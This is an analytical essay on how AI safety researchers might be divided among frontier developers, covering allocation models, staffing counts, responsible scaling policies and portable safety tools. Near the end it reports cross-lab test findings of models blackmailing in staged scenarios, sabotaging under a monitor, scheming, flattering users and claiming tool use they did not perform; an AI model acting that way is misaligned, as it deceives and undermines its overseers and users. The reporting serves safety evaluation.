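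Suppose safety at a developer has five parts, such as testing, monitoring and security against theft, and that they fail independently. Each part works 90% of the time at a careful developer and 50% of the time at a careless one. A new researcher raises one part's reliability by five percentage points. The table shows each developer's chance of avoiding disaster before and after the researcher arrives.

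| | Every part has to work (O-ring) | One working part is enough (Swiss cheese) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 59.0% → 62.3% | 99.999% → 99.9995% |
| Careless developer | 3.1% → 3.4% | 96.9% → 97.2% |

If every part has to work, the researcher does about ten times as much good at the careful developer, because the other parts there will probably work. On these numbers, the researcher should join the careful developer unless the careless one is more than ten times as likely to lead. If one working part is enough, another researcher adds very little at the careful developer but 0.3 points at the careless one.

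Real safety work only partly fits the O-ring picture. Security is close to an O-ring, because stolen model weights could undo everything else a company does. But methods for catching a misbehaving model overlap, so one can make up for another's failure. Kave also noted that people who believe in the O-ring picture might be less keen to work at any frontier developer. Even at the careful company in the example, the chance of disaster is nearly 38% after the researcher has done the job well.

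The O-ring argument can also count against concentration. If any single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, then the companies are the parts that all have to work, and perfecting one leaves the others as dangerous as before. Concentration therefore makes most sense when safety inside a company depends on its weakest part, but the world's safety depends mainly on one company. That would be the case in a fast takeoff with a clear leader, but not in a slow one with several careless developers.

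A minimum team size could also justify concentration. Suppose there were 60 researchers and three developers, and a team needed 40 people to both test new models properly and monitor the ones in use. Spreading out evenly would put 20 people at each developer and achieve little anywhere. If 15 people were enough, the same 60 could staff all three. The argument therefore works only if the minimum is more than half of the available researchers, because otherwise they could staff a second developer too.

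Raemon, another commenter in the thread, had a different threshold in mind, based on a company's whole culture. He thought Anthropic did not yet have a good enough safety culture, but that enough of its leaders and staff took the danger seriously that it might get there. He thought DeepMind was "too intractably far gone". He based these views on at least tens of hours spent trying to learn about and influence both companies. He worried that official decision processes in large organisations are often a façade and that incentives drive the real choices. He wanted Anthropic to explain publicly why the risk of human extinction is so hard to deal with, and to plan to argue, in at least some circumstances, for a worldwide government shutdown of AI development lasting 20 years or more.

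Raemon thought it would be good for the world to have at least one good developer, though he found it hard to say why. One possible reason is that rivals could no longer dismiss a safety measure as impractical once a successful competitor had adopted it, and regulators would have a working example to copy. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* hints at such copying. It notes that critics might call some of OpenAI's safety work derivative of Anthropic's, such as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities.

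### Doubts about the chosen company

The second version fails if researchers pick the wrong company as the safest. Akash, replying in the same thread, guessed that most people overestimate how much better Anthropic is than DeepMind. He thought DeepMind had given more thought to international coordination. Hassabis had supported an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and DeepMind's governance team had written about how countries could cooperate, while Anthropic had published very little on the subject. But Akash was also cautious about DeepMind because Google has the final say over it. His impression was that Google had been neutral towards or opposed to SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, while Anthropic eventually judged that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

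A deeper doubt is that safety-minded people may speed up the race itself. Several members of Anthropic's founding team helped to discover scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. By Anthropic's own account, the team also led the effort to train GPT-3. If that work brought powerful AI closer, the founders made the problem more urgent before they started a company to solve it. The usual defence, that others would soon have done the same, is weaker for people who were among the first to do it, though it is hard to establish how much GPT-3 sped things up.

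Safety work can also help a company compete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was developed partly as a safety technique and makes models much easier to sell. Anthropic defends such work as a foundation for later safety methods and points out that it may encourage other developers to invest in safety. A researcher who joins a developer to make it safer will probably also make it somewhat more competitive. Supporters of the second version count this as a benefit when the developer is the safest one.

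Supporters of concentration disagree with critics about people who work directly on making models more capable. The blogger awestover, who regrets having been too critical of Anthropic, argues that people who cannot be persuaded to leave this work should at least do it at Anthropic, or failing that at DeepMind, because both have safety teams and a better safety culture than OpenAI. But in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin objects that dozens of people do this work at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or DeepMind, because they believe that putting Anthropic at the frontier does good overall, which he disputes. Both claims can be true, because moving an engineer from OpenAI to Anthropic adds nobody to this work, whereas recruiting someone who would otherwise have stayed out of it does. Whether Anthropic's safety reputation helps the world therefore depends partly on which kind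 of person it attracts.

Samin also compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which once attracted a lot of talent because it was a non-profit but later broke promises to its safety team. The April Fools' post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* makes the same comparison satirically. It urges worried staff to leave and found a safer laboratory, as if this were a new idea, and gives the new company a non-profit board, like the one OpenAI had, that can dismiss the chief executive. Its serious point is that the argument for gathering at the safest company has persuaded people before, and each time it depended on the company not changing after they joined.

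In *Anthropic*, Matuschak faults the company's founding statement for leaving out incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all stand to gain a lot from moving faster, and he thinks a claim that they will resist needs much more justification. He also asks why other developers would take any notice of the safety research Anthropic publishes. This question is especially difficult for anyone who hopes the safest company will set a standard without being in the lead.

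### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has since changed a commitment that made it look different from its rivals. In 2023 it said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if they met safety standards, and that September it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI.

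Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy's appendix on commitments related to competitors remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July.

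The change was a response to a collective action problem. A company that stops alone takes on all the disadvantages of stopping, and if its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who takes significant responsibility for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people got the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause alone. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his post disagreed about how firm the promise had been. One quoted an older description of such commitments, under which a company delays development until its safeguards are ready, and thought it would be strange to assume an unstated exception for when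 rivals do not delay.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The parts he thinks matter most are regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board or the trust that oversees the company can block a big advance. A risk report that researchers inside the company help write may persuade one of them to block an advance. But the outcome depends on who holds those positions and what they believe at the time.

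The lead condition strengthens the case for helping Anthropic get ahead, because a bigger lead would give it more room to be careful. It would probably need a much bigger lead, since its largest on Epoch's index up to September 2026 equaled only about a month of progress.

If other developers reason the same way, helping Anthropic could make pauses less likely for a while. Suppose OpenAI is six months ahead and would use some of that time to fix a serious problem. Researchers who help Anthropic catch up would remove OpenAI's room to pause without giving Anthropic any. Their help creates time for caution only once Anthropic is clearly ahead. Moving the safest developer from a distant second to a close second may therefore be worse than not helping it, unless its research or example does enough good to outweigh the added pressure.

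### If the chosen developer comes second

Researchers who join the developer they think is most likely to lead, and guess wrong, gain little beyond whatever work the actual leader can use, because they had no other reason to prefer that developer. Those who join the safest developer may gain more even if it doesn't lead, but how much depends on how far it is behind the leader and how hard the safety problem turns out to be.

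In 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities for how hard AI safety will be. If it proves easy, catastrophe is unlikely whoever leads, and a researcher's choice of employer matters much less. If it proves practically impossible, Anthropic sees its role as gathering evidence that no known method works and warning governments and others so that they can stop anyone from building dangerous systems. A close second could do this nearly as well as the leader, because its models would show much the same dangers. Its warnings might even be more credible if it had more to lose by giving them, although the incentives Matuschak describes would make them harder to give.

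The middle possibility is that safety is difficult but achievable with enough work, and coming second does the most harm in this case. The leader needs the methods and has to choose to use them. The runner-up's careful practices will still do some good if the leader is only a few weeks ahead or takeoff lasts years, but they will come too late if the leader is months ahead in a fast takeoff. Without a significant lead, the runner-up would also not have promised to stop under its present policy.

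A researcher who gives the safest developer a 30% chance of leading should therefore think carefully about the 70% chance that it won't. At those odds, making the work slightly more useful if the developer doesn't lead is worth more than twice as much as an equal improvement if it does.

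## The case for spreading researchers across developers

If safety researchers spread out, most will work at developers that don't end up leading, but a few will already be at the one that does. Xu has argued that Anthropic has too many of the available safety researchers and Google DeepMind too few, and Shlegeris has argued that every major developer should have at least some. Neither calculated how many should work at each developer, which would require estimating each developer's chance of leading and assuming how quickly an extra researcher's contribution shrinks as a team grows.

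### Xu on Anthropic and DeepMind

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, the 2024 post that started the LessWrong thread, Xu wrote that DeepMind might well build the smartest models because it had plenty of talent and plenty of its own computing power. Anthropic rented its computing power, and could be in trouble if Amazon, for example, started building rival large models and stopped renting out most of its machines. Renting had not stopped Anthropic from competing by late 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index.

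Xu also argued that people choose employers for reasons, such as a pleasant workplace or location, that have little to do with where one more researcher would do the most good. Both had favoured Anthropic, but shortly before Xu wrote, DeepMind opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so wanting to live there was no longer a reason to choose Anthropic over DeepMind.

Xu claimed only that the next few researchers would probably do more good at DeepMind. A member of DeepMind's new Bay Area team welcomed the post and invited readers to apply. Another commenter thought that a few more safety researchers at DeepMind would neither solve nor worsen the problem of companies racing each other.

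### Shlegeris on ten people

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris considers companies that occasionally talk about the dangers of AI but do little about the risk that models will pursue aims of their own. He thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger from such a company. A careless company could plausibly be the clear leader, in his view, or one of several with similar systems, any of which could cause a disaster. He wants some capable safety staff at every major developer, even if the company gives them almost nothing to work with.

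He usually advises people who are thinking of resigning from a company with very few safety staff to stay, although it depends on their skills. He does not apply this to Anthropic, where many people will already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more person adds far less. He thinks working there can still make sense, especially for someone whose research other companies could use.

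The argument for spreading researchers across developers relies on diminishing returns, meaning each added researcher at a developer achieves less than the one before. The faster returns diminish, the more strongly the argument favours the neglected companies.

### A rule for dividing people up

Suppose there are *N* researchers to place, and developer *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of leading and receives *n*ᵢ of them. Let *f*(*n*) be the value of having *n* safety researchers at the company that leads. If only work at the leader counts, the expected value of a split is the sum of *p*ᵢ*f*(*n*ᵢ) over all developers.

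The best split makes this sum as large as possible. One more person at developer *i* adds about *p*ᵢ*f*′(*n*ᵢ), where *f*′ is the slope of the curve. If that product were higher at one developer than at another, moving somebody across would raise the total. At the best split it is therefore equal at every developer that has any staff, and the answer depends on the shape of *f*:

- **Logarithm.** If *f*(*n*) = ln *n*, every doubling of a team adds the same amount, so going from five people to ten is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. The slope is 1/*n*, so *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ has to be equal everywhere, and each developer gets people in proportion to its chance of leading.
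- **Power.** If *f*(*n*) = *n*ᵃ, with *a* between 0 and 1, the slope is *an*ᵃ⁻¹ and *n*ᵢ is proportional to *p*ᵢ raised to the power 1/(1 − *a*). For the square root, *a* is ½ and people go in proportion to the square of the probability.
- **Straight line.** If every researcher adds the same amount, the next one always does most good at the likeliest leader, and everybody should go there.

With 200 researchers and four developers, these are the best splits. The probabilities are purely illustrative.

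| Returns | A (45%) | B (30%) | C (20%) | D (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 90 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Square root | 121 | 54 | 24 | 1 |
| Straight line | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sending every researcher to A is the extreme case of the same rule, and the split gets close to it quickly as *a* approaches 1. At *a* = 0.9, about 98% of the researchers should go to A.

In practice, researchers choose employers one at a time, when most others already have jobs. Suppose 100 researchers work at A, 40 at B, 55 at C and 5 at D. With logarithmic returns, the next researcher adds about 0.0045 at A, 0.0075 at B, 0.0036 at C and 0.0100 at D. They do the most good at D, although D is only a ninth as likely to lead as A. With square-root returns, the next researcher adds the most at B, slightly less at A, and the least at D.

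B is a better choice than C under both curves, because C has more people and a smaller chance of leading. So advice like Xu's, to move from a well-staffed contender to a neglected one, can be right under different assumptions about returns. But advice to join a developer that will probably never lead is right only if the first few people there achieve a great deal.

A poor split of researchers across developers can reduce what they achieve by a lot or very little. The table below shows the loss as the number of ideally placed researchers who would achieve the same.

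| Split of 200 people (A, B, C, D) | Worth, if returns are logarithmic | Worth, if returns follow the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 60, 40, 10 | 200 | 192 |
| 121, 54, 24, 1 | 178 | 200 |
| 100, 40, 55, 5 | 191 | 191 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 165 | 149 |
| 200, 0, 0, 0 | no finite value | 121 |

The uneven starting position, with 100 people at A and five at D, wastes the equivalent of nine researchers out of 200 under either curve. Splitting everyone equally wastes 35 to 51 because it ignores the probabilities, and putting everyone at A wastes 79 if returns follow the square root. Someone unsure which curve is right loses less by dividing people in proportion to the probabilities than in proportion to the squared probabilities.

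The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so that last split would be infinitely bad merely because D has no team, which is absurd. A more sensible version is *f*(*n*) = ln(1 + *n*/*k*), where *k* is the team size at which a new member adds half as much as the first. With *k* = 10, the best split is 98, 62, 38 and 2. With *k* above 12.5, D should get nobody. So a small change in how useful the first dozen people are determines whether an outsider should have any safety staff.

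This analysis leaves out minimum team sizes and the gains from working together, either of which would strengthen the case for concentrating researchers at fewer developers.

### Evidence on diminishing returns

The best-known argument for logarithmic returns to research comes from a series of essays for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, in which Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that in any area with many separate problems, returns vary roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. For example, the problems might differ enormously in difficulty, with about as many taking between one and two units of effort as between two and four, or four and eight. If people solve the easiest ones first, each doubling of total effort leads to about the same number of new solutions.

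If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should follow a straight line. Cotton-Barratt found this pattern in American drug approvals, which have risen roughly linearly while spending has risen exponentially, though he noted that the pattern may have other causes. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already inferred logarithmic returns in 1978 from a similar observation about first-rate scientific discoveries.

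Cotton-Barratt treats logarithmic returns as a first approximation that holds over a reasonable range, and expects it to fail at the very start and end of a field. Early on, returns may be higher than the logarithm implies. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root one in new fields. Cotton-Barratt was not sure that the number of contributors is a good measure of progress.

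AI safety is a new field, so the square root may be the better guess, and under it more people would go to the favourites and almost nobody to the outsiders. But these results concern whole fields, and a safety team inside a company does more than research. It also tests models before release, sets up monitoring and argues with managers. The first person to do each of those jobs may be worth far more than the fifth, in which case returns would fall faster than in a research field. No published study seems to have measured the curve for safety teams, so choosing between the two is a matter of judgement.

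### Where safety staff work now

The companies do not publish figures for their safety staff. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked developers to list their technical safety teams and say how many people worked in each. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting more than ten people, all working on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). OpenAI listed its teams and two of their leaders, and Anthropic linked to web pages for several of its teams.

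The best outside estimate of safety staffing comes from Olson's March 2026 column, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* After the companies declined to give her figures, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count safety staff from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Glass.ai found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

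The split among the other three companies is less certain. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives OpenAI about 200 and xAI two or three. That would leave about 50 for DeepMind, but this estimate comes from subtracting a rounded figure from a rough total.

To compare these numbers with the rule, the next table gives the four companies the example's illustrative probabilities, in order of how long each has led on Epoch's index (xAI has never led). This comparison leaves open whether anyone can estimate the real probabilities.

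| Developer | Illustrative chance of leading | Estimated safety staff | Best split, logarithm | Best split, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 45% | about 200 | 168 | 225 |
| Anthropic | 30% | 119 | 112 | 100 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | about 50 | 75 | 45 |
| xAI | 5% | 2 or 3 | 19 | 3 |

On these probabilities, if returns grow with the square root of the number of researchers, the four companies' staffing is close to the best split, and the good the next researcher would do differs by only about 16% between the best and worst company. If returns are logarithmic, DeepMind is about 25 people short and xAI about 16 short, and the next researcher would do roughly nine times as much good at xAI as at OpenAI.

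Anthropic has about 2.3 times as many safety staff as DeepMind on this count. That ratio is right for someone who thinks Anthropic is 2.3 times as likely to lead if returns are logarithmic, or 1.5 times as likely if returns follow a square root. Anyone who gives the two companies equal chances should agree with Xu under either curve.

Hubinger's objection, that researchers at DeepMind probably have less computing power each, matters less here than it seems to. If each of them got half as much done, logarithmic returns from the team would fall by the same amount whatever its size, so the best split would not change. With square-root returns, the same drop in productivity would halve the best ratio of DeepMind researchers to Anthropic researchers.

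The counts could be badly wrong. Glass.ai counted people with vague job titles, temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. It also counted work on security and on protecting users' mental health, which is valuable but not what Xu or Shlegeris had in mind. But Olson concedes that the count probably misses some people, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told her it was too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. If so, the error may be larger for Anthropic than for the others, which would make Xu's case stronger than the table suggests.

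The low figure for xAI has some independent support. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the index, with a failing grade. Meta, which rose to fourth, named two teams but gave no headcount. Neither Olson's figures nor the table includes Meta.

Counting publications is a poor substitute for counting researchers. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers in DeepMind's index. The share about safety had been rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic, which would be surprising if it reflected staffing. But the analysis missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models. One commenter added that companies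 publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so publications can't show what fraction of their research is about safety.

### Whether ten people could do much

Xu's recommendation concerns two companies, each of which has dozens of safety staff, so it does not depend on what a tiny team can achieve. Shlegeris's recommendation does depend on that, and people with experience of large AI companies have disputed it.

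Part of the dispute is about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris imagined 3%. The estimate started at 1%, because ten people would be 1% of the researchers at a company with 1,000 of them. Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of the ideas with Shlegeris, argued for raising it to 3% because he expected the ten to want some things that a company would find reasonable for its own purposes, such as monitoring how staff use its models. Rohin Shah also started from 1% but went down to 0.3%. He reasoned that safety teams need less computing power than the teams that make models more capable, and that the company would presumably value their work less. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withdrawn. The promise was 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time, spread over four years.

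Shah thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%, so he did not consider this the main problem. His larger objection was that useful safety measures disrupt other people's work. Another commenter agreed, arguing that large systems barely function as it is, so anyone who wants to change one has to show that the benefit outweighs the risk of breaking it. Shah conceded an exception for monitoring the company's internal use of its models after the fact, because this would inconvenience few people. Shlegeris's side replied that Shah was generalising from Google, where the systems are more complicated than most.

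They came closer to agreement about who the ten would be. Shah thought that a carefully chosen group might get something done, and perhaps secure as much as 1% of the computing power, but that ten AI safety researchers picked at random probably would not accomplish much. The reply was that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that few safety researchers have. This weakens the case for spreading out as a general rule. Ten typical researchers sent to each outsider may achieve close to nothing, whereas at a company with an established team they would have experienced colleagues to guide them.

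Other commenters listed ways a company could make even a good team useless. It might divide its staff so strictly that the safety team cannot see what others are doing. One commenter thought this happens by default at any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people. The company might also decide that people who worry about these risks cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or it might use AI and a small trusted group to do most of its research, leaving out the ten during the critical period, when their presence matters most.

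A harsher critic, replying to *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, argued that none of the companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction. The critic concluded that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams, because governments would be easier to persuade to shut the companies down. The critic offered no evidence for the first claim. The second is a real concern even for people who reject the first, since ten employees with little influence might still help a careless company look responsible.

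### When several developers matter

The rule so far counts only work at the leading developer, which suits a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff with several companies close together, a developer that never leads could still cause a catastrophe. It would then be better to weight each developer by the chance that it has dangerous systems and handles them so badly that safety staff could prevent a catastrophe, rather than by its chance of leading.

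Suppose, again only for illustration, that A and B each have a 90% chance of building dangerous systems, C an 80% chance and D a 50% chance. Suppose also that the chance of a company being careless with them is 20% at A, 10% at B, 20% at C and 60% at D. Multiplying the two chances gives weights of 0.18, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.30. With logarithmic returns, 200 researchers should split into about 49, 25, 44 and 82, so D gets the most people even though it is the least likely to lead.

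This is the best case for Shlegeris's position. It doesn't require predicting who will lead, but it does require estimating how careless each company will be. Under it, most researchers would also go to the company where Shah's objections apply most strongly, because a company careless enough to need 82 safety researchers is unlikely to hire them or listen to them. The gain is large only if a company is careless about safety but still willing to employ careful people.

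### Putting it into practice

No one assigns safety researchers to companies, and in principle no one needs to. If returns are logarithmic, each newcomer can divide each developer's chance of leading by the number of safety researchers it already has, then join the developer with the highest result. If newcomers did this one after another, the overall split would correct itself.

However, they lack the information because the companies won't publish headcounts, and they will disagree about the probabilities. They also tend to choose at the same time. In the earlier example, D had five safety researchers. If 50 graduates saw that and all joined D, it would have 55, when its best share of the new total was 12 or 13. Applicants also can't join a safety team that a developer has decided not to have.

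Small teams are also hard to keep. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies partly because they thought their employer was reckless. He says most left because they found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another commenter counted about six people who publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest at its culture. OpenAI could lose four of about 200 people and still have a large team, at least in numbers. If returns to team size are logarithmic, losing four people from a team of ten does about 25 times as much damage.

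Joining a company with a poor safety record may also harm a researcher's later career. Xu advised people to think hard about whether working for any developer could do this, because of how the public might see them after an AI disaster short of extinction. He thought this a bigger question than whether to pick Anthropic or DeepMind. Climate campaigners may similarly distrust someone who worked for an oil company, even if that person was trying to reduce its emissions. A commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all worked at leading developers before taking senior positions at government institutes or non-profits. But all three had worked at OpenAI or Google's AI groups, and Xu was worried about how people would see such a career in future. The risk is probably greatest at the careless companies where Shlegeris most wants to see more safety staff.

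Xu's advice to individuals was much easier to follow. He thought it was a mistake to join Anthropic without considering DeepMind, and anyone can avoid that by applying to both.

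## The case for safety work that any developer can use

A researcher with offers from Anthropic and DeepMind has to pick one, and a third company may lead instead. The choice would matter less if the leading company could use the researcher's results no matter which company they joined, which is the aim of portable safety work.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth 1 if the researcher's employer leads, and a fraction *q* of that if another developer does. At an employer with probability *p* of leading, the expected value of the work is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. If one employer has a 45% chance of leading and another has a 20% chance, the work is worth 2.25 times as much at the first when none of its value carries over to other companies. If half its value carries over, it is worth 21% more at the first, and if 90% does, only 3% more. In that last case, a slightly better team at the second company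 would outweigh its lower odds.

Work carries over only if the employer releases the results in time, the results hold for the leader's models, and the leader adopts them. If the chances are 80%, 70% and 50%, the chance that work carries over, *q*, is only 28%, and the likelier leader is a 42% better choice.

### Research for a careless company

Shlegeris's advice on portable research, which he calls exportable, depends on whether a careless company is the clear leader. In *Ten people on the inside*, he first considers the case where it is, and says that responsible companies behind it should perhaps favour safety research the leader can import over reducing the risks from their own models. He expects far more people worried about AI risk to work outside the leader than inside it, and the outsiders could multiply what the few insiders achieve.

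He then imagines several companies level with each other, some of them careless. Staff at a careless one should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe rather than use their access to produce research for everyone. People elsewhere can do that research, but they cannot protect a company they don't work for.

In both situations, someone at the careless company has to want the research and be able to install it. If the leader has no such employee, *q* could be close to zero however good the research is. Portable work relies on the ten people Shlegeris wants at each company, so at least on his account it does not replace spreading researchers out.

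The research also has to be easy to adopt, because the insiders cannot disrupt other people's work. Shlegeris favours techniques that need little computing power and that one safety team can run by itself, even if they are complicated for that team. This is partly why Redwood works on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developer.

Some readers doubted that companies would behave as the plan requires. One pointed out that a company might not know it was behind, because its rivals keep details of their best models private. A responsible company that did not realize it was behind would keep working on its own models. Another reader suspected that a careless company would stop its staff from publishing evidence of danger but might also distrust evidence from elsewhere, and was unsure how to weigh the two possibilities. If both are true,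 most of the evidence would come from outsiders, whom the careless company would be unlikely to believe.

### How learning from human feedback spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has spread further than any other safety method. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published a way to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but struggle to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each clip. If the scores are *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))). The system learns to earn high scores, people compare more clips, and the cycle repeats. The researchers taught a simulated robot to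 do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, Anthropic and DeepMind had published their own versions of the method. Meta used it for its Llama 2 models in 2023.

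This is good evidence that a safety method can reach every major developer, but weaker evidence that a published paper is enough. Amodei and another of the paper's authors had helped found Anthropic, a third had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, and a fourth was still at DeepMind, so three of the four companies had at least one of the inventors on staff at some point. Meta had none, so its adoption is better evidence that a method can spread without its inventors. The method also took about five years to go from a simulated robot to a popular product, and then spread largely because it made models more useful to customers. A careless leader might adopt a method like that quickly but be much slower to adopt one that only reduced risk.

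### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could test the models themselves. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic's are in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's are in a parallel post (OpenAI, 2025).

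Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. For much of the work, one Claude model devised and simulated thousands of conversations, and another graded them. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, partly with attacks its own staff had devised.

| Tester | Behaviour tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping users do harm | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious |
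| Anthropic | Flattering users or feeding their delusions | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in staged scenarios | o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in scenarios altered for them |
| Anthropic | Sabotage under the eye of a monitor | Claude models succeeded more often, probably mostly because the test set-up suited them |
| OpenAI | Obeying a developer's instructions over a user's | Claude models slightly ahead of o3, and further ahead of the others |
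| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Making up facts | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| OpenAI | Scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Each company learned about its own models, but the tests worked less well on the other company's models. Anthropic had built its main set-up for Claude, and in it GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, often by claiming to use a tool they had not used. The set-up also discarded a model's reasoning between turns, which probably put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which people had tricked OpenAI's models. Claude did well on these, but somebody trying to trick Claude would have looked for different weaknesses.

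Findings about one company's models did not always hold for the other's. OpenAI concluded that reasoning models tended to do best across the tests. But Claude Opus 4 did worse on scheming when it reasoned, and in one jailbreak scenario Claude models resisted better with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's own reasoning model o4-mini also did badly on scheming. A developer that relied on reasoning as a safeguard because of OpenAI's overall finding could have been wrong about its own models.

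Neither company tried to fix the other's models, which would have required access to their training. The exercise is therefore evidence about whether tests work across developers' models, but it cannot settle whether a fix that works on Claude would work on GPT.

### Shared tools

Anthropic did not expect joint exercises to become a large part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues thought releasing test materials openly would reach more developers. Anthropic was already preparing to release several sets, including the sabotage tests and the blackmail scenarios.

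In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool similar to the auditor it had used on OpenAI's models. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, one model acts it out with the model under test, and another grades the conversation. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models from several developers.

Petri runs on Inspect, open-source software that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released in May 2024. Inspect handles the common parts of a test, such as loading the tasks, running the model and scoring the answers, so researchers can run the same test on models from different companies. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI found the lack of such shared tools inconvenient. It suggested standardising the software around tests and thought government institutes were well placed to help.

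Tools like these are probably the most portable safety work, since a developer can use them at little expense and without revealing anything about its models. But they only find problems, and the leader's own staff still have to decide whether to fix them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work with several developers could pass on lessons that papers and software leave out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

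In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, payment that never depends on their findings, and several evaluating organisations at each company.

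On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also reported a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but prevent the people best placed to compare companies' safety practices from doing so.

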